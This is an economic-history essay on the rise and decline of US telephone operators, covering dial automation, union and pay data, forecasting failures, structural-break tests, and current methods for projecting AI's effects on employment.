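The figures through 1980 come from censuses, and those in the last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In those rows, the telephone-company column covers central-office and directory-assistance operators, nearly all of whom worked for telephone companies.

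The total number of operators peaked around 1970, later than most popular histories suggest. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technology and Labor in Five Industries* (1979) reports that the number in the telephone industry had been falling since the mid-1950s. Private switchboards' share of all operators rose from about a fifth in 1940 to more than half in 1982, which suggests that until the peak they added operators faster than the telephone industry lost them.

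One popular figure for the number of operators in 1950 is much too high. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators* (2020), a blog post about Price's history, gives 342,000 operators at telephone companies and another million or so at private switchboards, which would make one working woman in 13 an operator. SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone* gives the same two numbers. That many operators would have made up a fifth of the country's clerical workers and outnumbered its secretaries by a third. The census total implies a share of about one working woman in 48.

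The figure of 342,000 is so close to the census count of all operators that it probably already includes those at private switchboards. The extra million may have started as a count of everyone who sometimes answered a private switchboard. ETHW's figure of more than 350,000 operators for AT&T alone in the late 1940s seems to reflect a similar mistake. Maine Public's *At a recent reunion in Maine, former operators recall the pre-smartphone era* gives more than 220,000 for the Bell System during the 1950s, which fits the census better and would leave around 140,000 operators for the independent companies and private switchboards combined.

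Conversable Economist also puts the number of operators in the telecommunications industry at 40,000 in 1984, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 146,000 in 1982. The lower number may cover only AT&T, which gave up its local companies when the Bell System broke up in 1984.

### Long-distance dialing and the operator's console

In November 1951, customers in Englewood, New Jersey, became the first in the country to dial their own long-distance calls. This threatened more of the operator's work than local dialing had, because each long-distance call took her much longer. She had to connect it through several cities and write a billing ticket, so machines had to handle both the switching and the billing.

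Output per hour of work in the telephone industry rose by an average of 9.2 percent a year between 1955 and 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total employment in the industry fell by almost 11 percent between 1957 and 1963, which the bureau attributes to dialing, electronic data processing and two recessions.

Operators kept the calls that needed a conversation. On a collect call, an operator had to ask the person called whether he would pay. On a person-to-person call, the caller paid a higher rate but owed nothing unless a particular person came to the telephone, so an operator had to find out who had answered. Operators also told callers at pay telephones when their first three minutes were up, and sent for the police or the fire department.

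In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, quoted in Conversable Economist, listed ten kinds of call that machines seemed unlikely to handle completely in the foreseeable future. They included person-to-person calls, credit-card calls, requests for information, and long-distance calls from coin telephones.

Automating part of the work on these calls was enough to reduce the number of operators. By the late 1970s, a customer could dial a collect or credit-card call herself, and an operator at an electronic console came on the line only long enough to complete it. The console did most of the switching and billing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that it made operators about 25 percent more efficient, which means labor per call fell by about a fifth. About three-quarters of the country's telephones had this service by 1979.

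Other machines took over whole tasks from operators. When someone called a disconnected number, a computer assembled a spoken explanation and gave the new number, so the companies that installed it no longer needed "intercept" operators. Another system, about to enter service in 1979, calculated the charge for a call from a pay telephone and checked that the caller had paid it.

Telephone companies also saved labor on directory inquiries without new machines. In some areas they began charging for inquiries, and people made fewer of them. In the equation from the beginning, this reduced the number of calls to operators but did not change the labor per call.

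Long-distance calls grew by an average of 9 percent a year in the decade before the bureau's report, more than doubling. Over roughly the same period, from 1970 to 1980, the number of operators of all kinds fell by 27 percent.

### The last manual exchange

Manual switching in the Bell System ended 38 years after Sullivan's testimony, when Pacific Bell converted Santa Catalina Island to automatic switching at midnight on June 4, 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross think the Depression and the war were too short to explain the delay, and they put more weight on how little the machines saved in small exchanges.

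By then the completion of dial service had little effect on the number of operators nationally. The 1980 census counted 315,000 operators, more than in 1940, even though almost none of them connected ordinary local calls for a telephone company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1978) described their work as making connections, giving information, and helping with special services such as collect calls.

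### Speech recognition and the office switchboard

In the 1990s computers also began to handle operators' conversations with callers. A caller could say the name of a city and a business, or answer "yes" to a collect call, and software would recognize the words. Vault, a publisher of career guides, lists speech recognition, direct dialing and computerized billing as the technologies that eliminated most operators' jobs at telephone companies.

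Different equipment replaced operators at private switchboards. Some businesses gave each employee a direct number, so calls no longer passed through the switchboard. Others installed menus that let callers choose a department by pressing a key. Edinformatics, an educational website, also mentions voice mail, which recorded the messages that operators used to write down.

These changes came later than the automation of the telephone companies. In 1982, 54 percent of operators' jobs were at private switchboards. By the late 2000s the share was seven out of eight, according to *Communications Equipment Operators*, an entry in a federal career guide. The number of private switchboard operators still fell by 79 percent between 1982 and 2025, while the number of telephone-company operators fell by 98 percent.

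Some of the work on Baker's list disappeared because people stopped wanting it. Few people now make person-to-person calls or look for pay telephones, because most people carry their own telephones and can be reached directly. A forecaster who considered only whether machines could place these calls would have missed this drop in demand.

### Who lost the later jobs

According to ETHW, unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating "technological unemployment". The company answered that normal turnover and retirement accounted for most of the lost jobs.

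The national figures support the company's account. The number of Bell operators fell about 20 percent, from more than 220,000 in the 1950s to just over 175,000 in 1965. If that took ten years, the company had to reduce its operator workforce by about 2 percent a year, which it could do without layoffs even if only one in ten operators left each year. But operators could not always move to where the vacancies were.

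Women also found other work at the telephone companies, which had rarely happened in the 1920s. Between 1960 and 1978, the number of women in the industry rose by almost 23 percent while the number of operators fell. Most of these women were operators or clerical workers, so growth in clerical jobs must have more than offset the loss of operators' jobs. Women's share of the industry's jobs still fell, from 57 to 50 percent, because installation and repair jobs, which companies had traditionally given to men, grew faster. Around 1970, equal-rights laws led companies to start hiring women as installers and men as operators.

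Outside the telephone industry, offices were still expanding. According to Hunt and Hunt, the number of secretaries grew from 1 million in 1950 to about 4 million in 1980. The number of typists fell, from just over a million in the 1970 census to 800,000 in the 1980 census, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 40,400 typists and word processors today. The definitions differ somewhat, but typists seem to have lost an even larger share of their jobs since 1970 than operators have.

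Bell had long excluded Black women, but by 1980 they made up about 14 percent of the women in communications-equipment jobs, nearly all of whom were telephone operators. Hunt and Hunt describe this as a particularly heavy concentration compared with other clerical work. Because Black women had gained access to the occupation only a few decades before it began to disappear, they bore a larger share of its later losses than of its losses in the 1920s and 1930s.

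### Pay and the unions

Women were leaders as well as members of the operators' unions. Historic New England's *Women in the Workplace* describes a Southern New England Telephone booklet from March 1947, when the company's operators belonged to a Connecticut union in which women could serve as officers. The next month, about 350,000 telephone workers across the country went on strike for a single national raise, but their unions settled for less with individual companies. Later that year, many of those unions joined to form the Communications Workers of America.

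By 1979, union contracts covered essentially all telephone workers below the rank of supervisor. Most major contracts barred the company from using outside labor if this would cause layoffs. Benefits could also be generous. Gail Simpson, who worked for the telephone company for 32 years, told Maine Public that her insurance paid 99 percent of the cost of her five children's births and medical care. She also had life insurance and a pension.

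The unions' effect on wages is harder to measure, because the federal pay figures published annually since 1947 can't show what operators would have earned without a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1970) reports that telephone workers earned an average of $3.48 an hour in December 1968. Its *Industry Wage Survey* (1971) gives $3.62 for telephone and telegraph workers together in late 1969. Pay had risen by about 4 percent a year since 1960. These averages probably overstate what operators earned, because they include installers and repairmen, and operators were traditionally paid less than men.

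Comparing the two kinds of operators is more informative. In May 2019, according to Vault, the median telephone operator earned $35,750 a year and the median switchboard operator $30,610, a difference of 17 percent. Telephone companies had a long history of union contracts, while private switchboard operators worked for all kinds of employers, many without unions. The gap is consistent with unions raising pay, but telephone companies were also large firms, which tend to pay more anyway. By 2025 the difference had shrunk to 8 percent.

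The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* also allows a comparison with other clerical workers:

| Occupation | Median annual pay, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | $58,260 |
| Word processors and typists | $49,280 |
| Order clerks | $46,170 |
| File clerks | $43,600 |
| Telephone operators | $41,740 |
| Data-entry keyers | $41,340 |
| Office-machine operators | $40,960 |
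| Switchboard operators | $38,630 |
| All occupations | $50,980 |

Switchboard operators earned about 7 percent more than experienced typists in the 1926 survey of large-city firms, but 22 percent less in 2025. Their pay changed little relative to that of office-machine operators, from 3 percent less in 1926 to 6 percent less in 2025. So typists' pay may have risen unusually fast, perhaps because the remaining typists do more specialized work. All the clerical jobs in the table are shrinking, and operators' pay might compare worse with that of clerical workers whose jobs are growing.

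### Forecasts since 1955

At the 1955 hearings on automation, the union president Joseph Beirne was pessimistic about telephone jobs and Clifton Phalen of Michigan Bell was optimistic. Beirne was closer to the truth for the next eight years, when telephone companies cut both operators and total employment. Phalen's optimism looked better later, as the industry grew from 706,000 employees in 1960 to 992,400 in 1978, though fewer of them were operators.

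Baker thought in 1964 that the decline in operators' relative importance might be nearly over, and she quoted an AT&T executive who expected to need "about the same number of operators we need now, perhaps more". The prediction held up for several years, though Conversable Economist calls it "clearly off-base". Operators' share of all employment had fallen from 0.64 percent in 1950 to 0.58 percent in 1960, but it was still 0.57 percent in 1970, so someone who checked Baker's forecast after six years would have judged it a success. The share then dropped sharply, to 0.32 percent in 1980.

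The executive's forecast was less accurate, since it was about his own company. By 1982, all the country's telephone companies together had fewer operators than Bell alone had employed in 1965.

In 1979, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggested that the decline might not continue in the 1980s if demand for service grew fast enough. Some people in the industry thought the number of operators might even increase unless somebody soon discovered a new technology. Speech recognition later proved to be such a technology.

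A few years later the bureau published a detailed projection for 1982 to 1995, based on staffing ratios (the share of an industry's workers in a given occupation). Hunt and Hunt split the projected change in each occupation into three parts. The first is the change that would occur if the occupation grew as fast as total employment. The second comes from the industries that employ it growing faster or slower than average. The third comes from changes in staffing ratios, including those caused by technology.

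| Thousands of jobs | Telephone companies: central office | Telephone companies: directory assistance | Private switchboards | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1982 | 108.7 | 37.5 | 169.6 | 315.8 |
| Growth in total employment | +30.5 | +10.5 | +47.6 | +88.6 |
| Faster growth of their industries | +8.1 | +2.8 | +25.7 | +36.6 |
| Changes in staffing ratios | −60.4 | −7.7 | −31.6 | −99.7 |
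| Projected for 1995 | 86.9 | 43.1 | 211.3 | 341.4 |

The bureau did expect technology to save a great deal of labor. If staffing ratios had stayed the same, the number of central-office operators would have grown to 147,300, but the bureau assumed that technology and other changes would cut the number needed by about 41 percent. Relative to the occupation's size in 1982, this was the largest such reduction among the clerical jobs in the study.

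For private switchboards, the bureau assumed a reduction of only 13 percent, too little to offset the growth of the businesses that used them, so it projected 25 percent more switchboard operators. The later counts don't show how accurate this projection was for 1995, but the growth did not last. By 2021 there were 49,000 switchboard operators, less than a quarter of the number projected for 1995.

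More recent projections have all had the right direction. These are the bureau's figures for switchboard operators:

| Period | Starting number | Projected number | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2031 | 49,000 | 37,200 | −2.7% |
| 2023 to 2033 | about 45,000 | about 34,000 | −2.8% |
| 2025 to 2035 | 35,400 | 26,200 | −3.0% |

The first row comes from Money Talks News, a personal-finance site. The second follows from the expected loss of 11,300 jobs, or roughly 25 percent, in NewsNation's *The 10 jobs expected to decline over the next decade*. (The bureau named AI as one of the technologies likely to reduce office employment in that decade.)

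Both earlier projections underestimated how fast the number of switchboard operators would fall. By 2025 it was already below the figure projected for 2031, and it had fallen by nearly 10,000 in two years, most of the ten-year loss in the second projection. The editions may not be perfectly comparable, but only a large difference in methods could explain the discrepancy.

All three projections are close to the long-run trend. The number of switchboard operators fell by an average of 3.1 percent a year between 1982 and 2021, and by 7.8 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. If the faster rate continued, about 16,000 would be left in 2035 instead of 26,200. But that rate is based on only four years, starting in the middle of a pandemic.

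The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Employment Projections* (2026), published on August 27, 2026, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. Over the same period, the number of telephone-company operators nationwide is projected to fall by 27.6 percent, from about 3,500 to 2,500. Only typists and word processors are expected to decline faster.

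## Which part of the extrapolation failed, and whether the break could be seen

### Rebuilding the forecast

Telephone companies had 73,000 operators in 1910 and 134,600 in 1920. A forecaster in 1920 could have extended this growth by assuming either the same percentage increase every ten years or the same number of extra operators:

| Operators at telephone companies | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
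| Same percentage increase as in 1910–1920 | 248,000 | 458,000 |
| Same number added as in 1910–1920 | 196,000 | 258,000 |
| Actual number | 182,000 | 153,000 |

Nobody seems to have published such a projection at the time. These figures, and the other reconstructions from the same censuses, are new calculations.

Adding the same number of operators each decade gave a forecast only 8 percent too high in 1930. Anyone who checked it then would have thought the old trend was still a good guide, although almost a third of Bell telephones already had dials. By 1940 the same forecast was 69 percent too high, and the forecast based on percentage growth was three times too high.

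The number of operators depends on both the number of calls and the labor per call, so it can't show by itself which part of the extrapolation failed. The Census of Electrical Industries lets us separate the two, using telephone companies' women employees as a stand-in for operators. Calls grew by an average of 10.2 percent a year between 1902 and 1917. At that rate, they would have reached about 153 billion in 1937. The companies employed 7.83 women per million calls in 1917, so they would have needed 1.2 million women to handle that many calls at the same ratio. In fact, they handled 33.6 billion calls in 1937 and employed 203,000 women.

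The forecast is therefore 5.9 times too high. This error is the product of an error about calls and an error about labor per call:

forecast women / actual women = (forecast calls / actual calls) × (forecast labor per call / actual labor per call)

5.9 = 4.56 × 1.29

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 1.774 = 1.516 + 0.258, so the error can be divided between the two factors. Slower growth in calls accounts for about 85 percent of it, and the fall in labor per call for about 15 percent.

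The starting year matters somewhat. Calls more than doubled between 1902 and 1907, and a forecaster who left out those five years would have extended a growth rate of 6.7 percent, which gives 81 billion calls and 631,000 women in 1937. The error is then smaller, and the shares are about 77 and 23 percent.

Most of the forecast's error had nothing to do with machines, though the popular story blames them for it. The next table shows what a forecaster in 1917 would have projected for 1937 with perfect knowledge of call volume, good knowledge of dial switching, both or neither. The second row assumes that half of all telephones would have dials and that each dial would save three-quarters of the labor on its calls, the middle of the range AT&T's engineers expected.

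| Women employees in 1937 | Calls grow as in 1902–1917 | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|
| Labor per call stays at its 1917 level | 1,200,000 | 263,000 |
| Half of telephones have dials | 750,000 | 165,000 |

A forecast that correctly accounted for dial switching but extrapolated the past growth in calls would have been almost four times too high, while one that ignored dial but used the actual number of calls would have been only 29 percent too high.

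### Ninety-nine million telephones

From 1922 to 1937, every survey found between 1,700 and 1,730 calls per telephone, so calls grew slowly because the number of telephones did. If telephones had continued to multiply as they did between 1902 and 1917, there would have been 99 million in 1937 instead of 19 million, in a country of 129 million people including infants. A forecaster in 1917 could have done this calculation and seen that growth in calls would eventually have to slow.

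The timing of the break was much harder to foresee. The country had one telephone for every nine people in 1917 and one for every six or seven in both 1927 and 1937, so many people still had no telephone.

This runaway projection comes close to the claim that telephones would need most young women. At the highest turnover AT&T reported, 40 percent a year, telephone companies with 1.2 million operators would have to recruit 480,000 women annually. Census figures in Feigenbaum and Gross show about 8.2 million white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 living off farms in 1940, or about 820,000 for each year of age. The companies would have had to hire nearly six in ten of these women at some point. But the projection assumes that employment kept growing at its 1902 to 1917 rate, and that growth was long over when Orbach wrote his memo in 1930.

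### How far to trust the split

The forecast had already failed by 1927, before the Depression reduced calls for reasons no one could have predicted from a trend. It implied that the companies would employ 453,000 women that year, but they employed 243,000. Labor per call had hardly changed since 1917, so 97 percent of that error came from overestimating the number of calls.

If calls had kept growing as fast as they did between 1922 and 1927, there would have been 52 billion in 1937. If the Depression caused the whole difference between that and the actual 33.6 billion, it would account for about a quarter of the total error. Slower growth for other reasons would account for another 61 percent.

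Some of the women were clerks or bookkeepers, whose numbers grew while dial was replacing operators, so labor per call fell more for operators than for women employees as a whole. Operators made up 65 percent of telephone workers in cities in 1920 and 55 percent in 1940. Applying those shares to all employees in 1917 and 1937 gives a 30 percent fall in operators per call, compared with 23 percent in women employees per call. The split then becomes 81 and 19.

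The hardest problem is that nobody knows how much labor each call would have needed without dial. The number of women per million calls rose by 7.5 percent between 1917 and 1922. At that rate, it would have reached about 10.5 in 1937 instead of falling to 6.05. Measured against that path, labor per call accounts for 27 percent of the error. This probably overstates the effect of dial, since the extra work in large networks levels off once most calls pass through two exchanges.

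The two factors also affected each other, because higher rates would have discouraged some calls, with or without dial. The split shows where the forecast differed from the record, but not what would have happened if Bell had never adopted dial switching.

### Testing for a break

Economists have developed formal tests for structural breaks. In 1960 Gregory Chow published the best-known one, which applies when the possible date of the break is known in advance. The researcher fits one trend line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

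F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / k] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k)]

R is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. Each line has k coefficients, here a starting level and a slope, and n is the number of observations. The manual for the statistics program Stata describes an equivalent method, which fits one equation with extra terms that apply only after the break, then tests whether those terms are zero.

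The national record of telephone calls has eight observations, one every five years from 1902 to 1937. A single straight line fitted to the logarithm of calls leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.434. Fitting separate lines to 1902–1917 and 1922–1937 reduces the sum to 0.085, which gives an F statistic of 8.2. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 6.9 less than 5 percent of the time, so the break between 1917 and 1922 is statistically significant.

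But 1917 was chosen in hindsight. A break after 1912 gives an F of 8.5, and one after 1907 gives 7.4. The three dates fit almost equally well, and the two earlier ones place the start of the slowdown before Bell installed any dials. The test also has only four more observations than fitted parameters, so its result relies heavily on its assumptions. One of these, noted in *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024), is that the errors follow a normal distribution.

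When researchers don't know the date of a break, they calculate F for every permitted date and take the largest value. They need a higher threshold for this test, because the largest of many values can be high by chance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that this method also excludes dates near either end of the data, where one of the lines would be fitted to too few observations. If 15 percent of the dates are excluded at each end, a forecaster with annual figures for 1902 to 1937 could not detect a break in the last five years, the years she would care about most.

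Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method compares every allowable way of dividing the data into segments and picks the one with the smallest total squared error. Eight observations can form at most 36 segments, so the computation is trivial, but the result would mean little. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that some methods for estimating the uncertainty in a break's date can give a range as long as the whole sample, even when the break is very large.

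The record for labor per call is even thinner. Chow's test fits two separate lines, which have four coefficients between them, so it needs at least five figures. The published series on women employees starts in 1917 and did not have five until 1937. The test does indicate a break after 1922, but this is because the last three figures happen to lie almost exactly on a straight line. If the companies had employed 6.2 women per million calls in 1937 instead of 6.05, the result would not have been significant.

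None of these tests existed in the 1920s. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, dates the methods for finding a break at an unknown time to the previous fifteen years. He demonstrates them on labor productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing. Labor productivity is output per unit of labor, the inverse of a measure like labor per call.

The telephone companies had much better data than the national surveys provided, since they measured the work in each exchange every month. Researchers can pool such records to test for breaks across many places. But the companies chose the cutover dates, so they hardly needed a statistical test to find them.

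### Errors in the same direction

Forecasters can also look for a break by tracking their own errors. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, divides each successive forecast error by the usual size of an error and adds up the results. If the old relationship still holds, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, and the sum stays near zero. If the sum drifts past a set limit, the relationship has probably changed.

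The next table applies the same idea to telephone calls. At each survey, one forecast extends the average growth since 1902, and the other extends only the growth of the previous five years. The percentages show how far the actual number of calls was above or below each forecast.

| Survey | Actual calls (billions) | Forecast from average growth since 1902 | Forecast from last five years' growth |
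|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 13.7 | 25.5 (−46%) | 25.5 (−46%) |
| 1917 | 21.8 | 22.6 (−3%) | 16.6 (+32%) |
| 1922 | 24.6 | 35.5 (−31%) | 34.7 (−29%) |
| 1927 | 31.6 | 36.6 (−14%) | 27.8 (+14%) |
| 1932 | 30.0 | 45.6 (−34%) | 40.5 (−26%) |
| 1937 | 33.6 | 40.4 (−17%) | 28.6 (+18%) |

(The 1912 survey left out the smallest companies, which explains a little of the first error.)

The forecaster who uses average growth overestimates six times in a row, even though she updates the average after every survey. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, six errors in the same direction would happen by chance only once in 32 times. In 1922 she would have had only three such errors, which would happen by chance one time in four. The evidence of a slowdown became persuasive in the 1930s, when most people already knew that growth had slowed.

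In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) attribute such runs mainly to location shifts, which are changes in the average level around which something fluctuates. Suppose calls grow by 10 percent in an average year, and then the average drops to 2 percent. A forecaster who keeps using 10 percent will be about 8 points too high each year until she updates that figure.

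A model can be wrong in other ways without its forecasts repeatedly missing in the same direction. If a forecaster leaves out something that affects calls, such as the weather, her forecasts will be less precise, but as long as the average weather stays the same, they will be too high about as often as too low. Even a model that described the past perfectly would fail after a location shift. Many economic models are especially vulnerable because they are built on the assumption that a variable will return to its old average, so after a shift they keep predicting a recovery that doesn't happen.

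One remedy is to rely on the most recent change, as the second forecaster does. Her errors are about as large as the first forecaster's, but they alternate between too high and too low, and after 1912 they nearly cancel out. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance. The forecasts usually become more erratic, but the forecaster avoids long runs of errors in one direction.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, propose a similar approach for a change in the trend itself. They treat a series of growing errors with the same sign as a signal that the trend has changed, correct the next forecasts by the size of the recent errors, and then replace those corrections with a new trend. These methods help only after a break has started, so a forecaster in 1917 who wanted to know whether machines would replace operators needed a different kind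 of information.

### What people could have seen

*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) separates the regular forces in an economy from the events that cause sudden shifts. The demand for money, for example, normally depends on prices, incomes and interest rates. The Banking Act of 1984 changed that relationship by letting banks pay interest on deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. A forecaster who followed only the usual economic variables would have missed the change. For telephone operators, the regular forces were population, incomes and telephone rates, and the shift came from the engineering department's work on automatic switching.

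Whether a break is predictable also depends on what information the forecaster has. Castle and colleagues give the example of Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in 1769, which a Maori on the shore could not have predicted but an observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have. They list six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable in principle, and relevant information must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The forecasting model must include that information, there must be a workable way to choose the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to use.

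AT&T met the first three conditions by 1917, when its engineers recommended dial for large cities. Their comparisons with manual switching were better evidence than any employment trend because they dealt directly with labor per call. But their memo was internal, and outsiders who relied on census totals had no comparable evidence.

Installation plans were the most precise warning, since preparing an exchange took two to three years. Anyone who collected them could have forecast the next two years very well, but they would have been of little use for the next ten, because most cutovers that far ahead were not yet planned.

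Local hiring could give warning just before an exchange converted, but over a longer period it was misleading. The exchange that converted in 1927 had cut its trainees by more than half the year before. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross find that operators' share of young women's jobs was rising rapidly in cities that were about to convert, while young women's overall employment was not changing unusually. This fits their view that the company automated where its need for labor was growing fastest. A girl in such a city who judged the job's prospects by the company's recent hiring would have been most optimistic shortly before the cutover.

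The age of the operators also changed before their total number began to fall. Telephone companies had more operators in 1930 than ever before, but the share who were young, white, American-born women had fallen from 68.5 percent in 1920 to 59.2 percent. Among working women in this group aged 16 to 20, the share employed as operators peaked in 1920, ten years before the total number of operators did.

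It would be tempting to call this an early sign of dial, but the places don't match:

| Share of working white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who were telephone-company operators | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns of 2,000 to 5,000 people | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Cities of 20,000 to 50,000 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Cities of more than 200,000 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The share fell by a fifth in the smallest towns, where dial was rare, and hardly changed in the largest cities, where Bell was converting many exchanges. Something else must have caused most of the early decline, perhaps slower growth in small-town telephone service. An observer in 1930 who took the aging of the workforce as a warning about dial would have been right about the next decade but wrong about what had caused most of the aging. Comparing exchanges shortly before and after their cutovers would have shown dial's effect much more reliably.

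### Whether, when and how fast

The evidence available in 1917 was good for predicting whether machines would replace operators on local calls in large cities, but less useful for predicting when. At any time in the 25 years after the first automatic exchange opened in 1892, a forecaster could have made a reasonable case that Bell was about to adopt the technology. Once Bell had decided to adopt it, forecasters could predict when individual exchanges would switch, but only a few years ahead.

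The pace of conversion to dial was the hardest part to predict, even after conversion had started. Bell had dials on 3.6 percent of its telephones in 1922 and 32 percent in 1930. A forecaster in 1930 could have drawn a straight line through these two figures or fitted an S-curve, the usual shape for the spread of a new technology. In the simplest S-curve, the ratio of converted to unconverted telephones grows by a constant percentage each year.

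| Bell telephones with dials | 1940 | Conversion complete |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 1922 and 1930 | 67% | about 1950 |
| S-curve from 1922 and 1930 | 92% | about 1947 (99%) |
| Actual | 60% | 1978 |

The S-curve does much worse, despite seeming more sophisticated. It assumes that the last telephones will be as easy to convert as the first, so conversion slows only because fewer remain. But the remaining exchanges were smaller and had less to gain from conversion, and the Depression interrupted the planning of new cutovers.

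Misjudging the speed of conversion can produce a large error in a forecast of employment. If each dial telephone saves two-thirds of the labor on its calls, the actual conversion of 60 percent by 1940 reduces labor per call by 40 percent, while the 92 percent projected by the S-curve reduces it by 61 percent. For the same number of calls, a forecaster using the S-curve would have expected about a third fewer operators in 1940 than the companies needed. Her forecast would have been wrong because she misjudged the rollout, even though she was right about the machine and how much labor it saved on each call.

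### A forecast that defeats itself

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Castle and colleagues compare this to repairing a car's brakes because of a forecast that they would otherwise cause an accident. If the driver later has to stop suddenly and the brakes work, she does not complain to the garage that the accident never happened.

Predictions that manual switching would need more women than managers could hire may have prevented that shortage by giving managers a reason to buy machines. The documents partly support this, since AT&T's engineers considered the shortage of operators when they recommended dial in 1917. Orbach's memo came too late to have started the process.

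To support this defense, a historian would need to show that managers relied on the forecast and would have kept manual switching without it. Bell might have automated large cities for the savings alone, even with plenty of applicants. Without that evidence, anyone could excuse a failed prediction of disaster by saying that somebody must have prevented it.

Automation explains only the part of the error that came from labor per call, which was between 15 and 27 percent for the projection from 1902 to 1917. Managers bought dial equipment partly so that the network could keep growing, not to slow the growth in calls.

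The forecast about young women can also be checked against the calls people actually made in 1937. Switching those calls manually would have required about 263,000 women at the 1917 ratio, or about 352,000 if labor per call had kept rising as it did between 1917 and 1922. Replacing 40 percent of the larger number each year would have taken about 141,000 recruits, roughly one for every six young, white, American-born women reaching working age off the farms. Hiring that many would have been a serious problem for a company as selective as Bell, but Bell would not have needed anywhere near most of the young women in American cities.

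## How AI's effects on jobs are projected now

Forecasters of AI's effects on jobs need the same two quantities as forecasters of telephone operators, the demand for the work and the labor per unit. Labor per unit depends in turn on what machines can do and how quickly employers adopt them. Each of the main methods in use today covers only part of this:

| Method | What forecasters extend | What they hold fixed or leave out |
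|---|---|---|
| Official projections | Past trends in output, productivity and staffing | The pace of technological progress |
| Exposure scores | Nothing, since they rate tasks at one date | Demand and adoption |
| Capability trends | AI's test scores and the speedups it provides | Demand, and adoption outside AI companies |
| Demand models | The response of sales to lower prices | The need for some human labor |

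### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts its ten-year projections with the labor force and total output, then projects output and employment in about 300 industries. It uses staffing ratios to divide each industry's workers among about 800 occupations. For one occupation in one industry, the calculation amounts to

jobs = output × workers per unit of output × the occupation's share of those workers

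Suppose an industry employs 100,000 people, 12,000 of them in customer service. Over ten years its output grows by 20 percent and the number of workers per unit of output falls by 10 percent, so it employs 108,000. If the share in customer service falls from 12 to 10 percent, the number of customer service jobs falls by a tenth, to 10,800, even though the industry employs more people overall.

AI could change any of the three factors, but the bureau assumes that productivity will grow roughly as it has in the past. It argues that faster growth would not change employment if it were the same in every industry, since output would rise equally. Uneven gains would move jobs between industries, but the bureau has no data on where those gains would occur.

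The bureau also assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so they can't show whether AI will leave many people out of work. It describes them as what would happen if its assumptions held. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has historically.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does make some allowance for AI. According to a bureau presentation, its analysts used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study. They then looked for ways that AI might raise productivity, replace workers or create demand, and adjusted the projections conservatively. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes case studies of this approach, including one on legal work, where AI can shorten document review. In the resulting projections, employment grows by 5.2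 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals from 2023 to 2033 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *AI impacts in BLS employment projections*).

In the August 2026 release, the bureau expects AI to reduce some kinds of employment and increase others. It projects that office and administrative occupations will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major group, and names AI as one of several causes. That is a decline of 4 percent in ten years, compared with 16 percent for telephone companies' operators in the 1930s. It projects that employment will grow by 7.3 percent in computer and mathematical occupations and by 34.6 percent among data scientists. The bureau also expects AI to create jobs in data centers and in the power industry that supplies them.

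In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a factsheet published the same day, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects most of the changes from AI to be in computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and law. The Bureau justifies using historical trends by arguing that employers take time to fit new technology into their work. The history of dial service supports this argument for the country as a whole, but not for a single exchange, where most of the change came in one night.

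### Exposure scores

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The best-known early study is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

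Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do, not how many employers would use them or how demand would change. Many people took the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but total employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, applied a narrower definition to large language models. It counted a task as exposed if a model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Some tasks met this standard only with extra software built around the model, so the paper gave each occupation three scores. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three exposed directly and four only with extra software, scores 30 percent if the software-dependent tasks are left out, 50 percent if they count half, and 70 percent if they count fully. The paper estimated that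 about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five sets of scores. Three are theoretical, including those by Eloundou and colleagues. The other two are based on records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's researchers match work-related uses of its Claude models to occupational tasks, and give more weight to tasks that Claude performs outright than to those where it assists. Microsoft's researchers match conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities and account for how often the AI succeeds.

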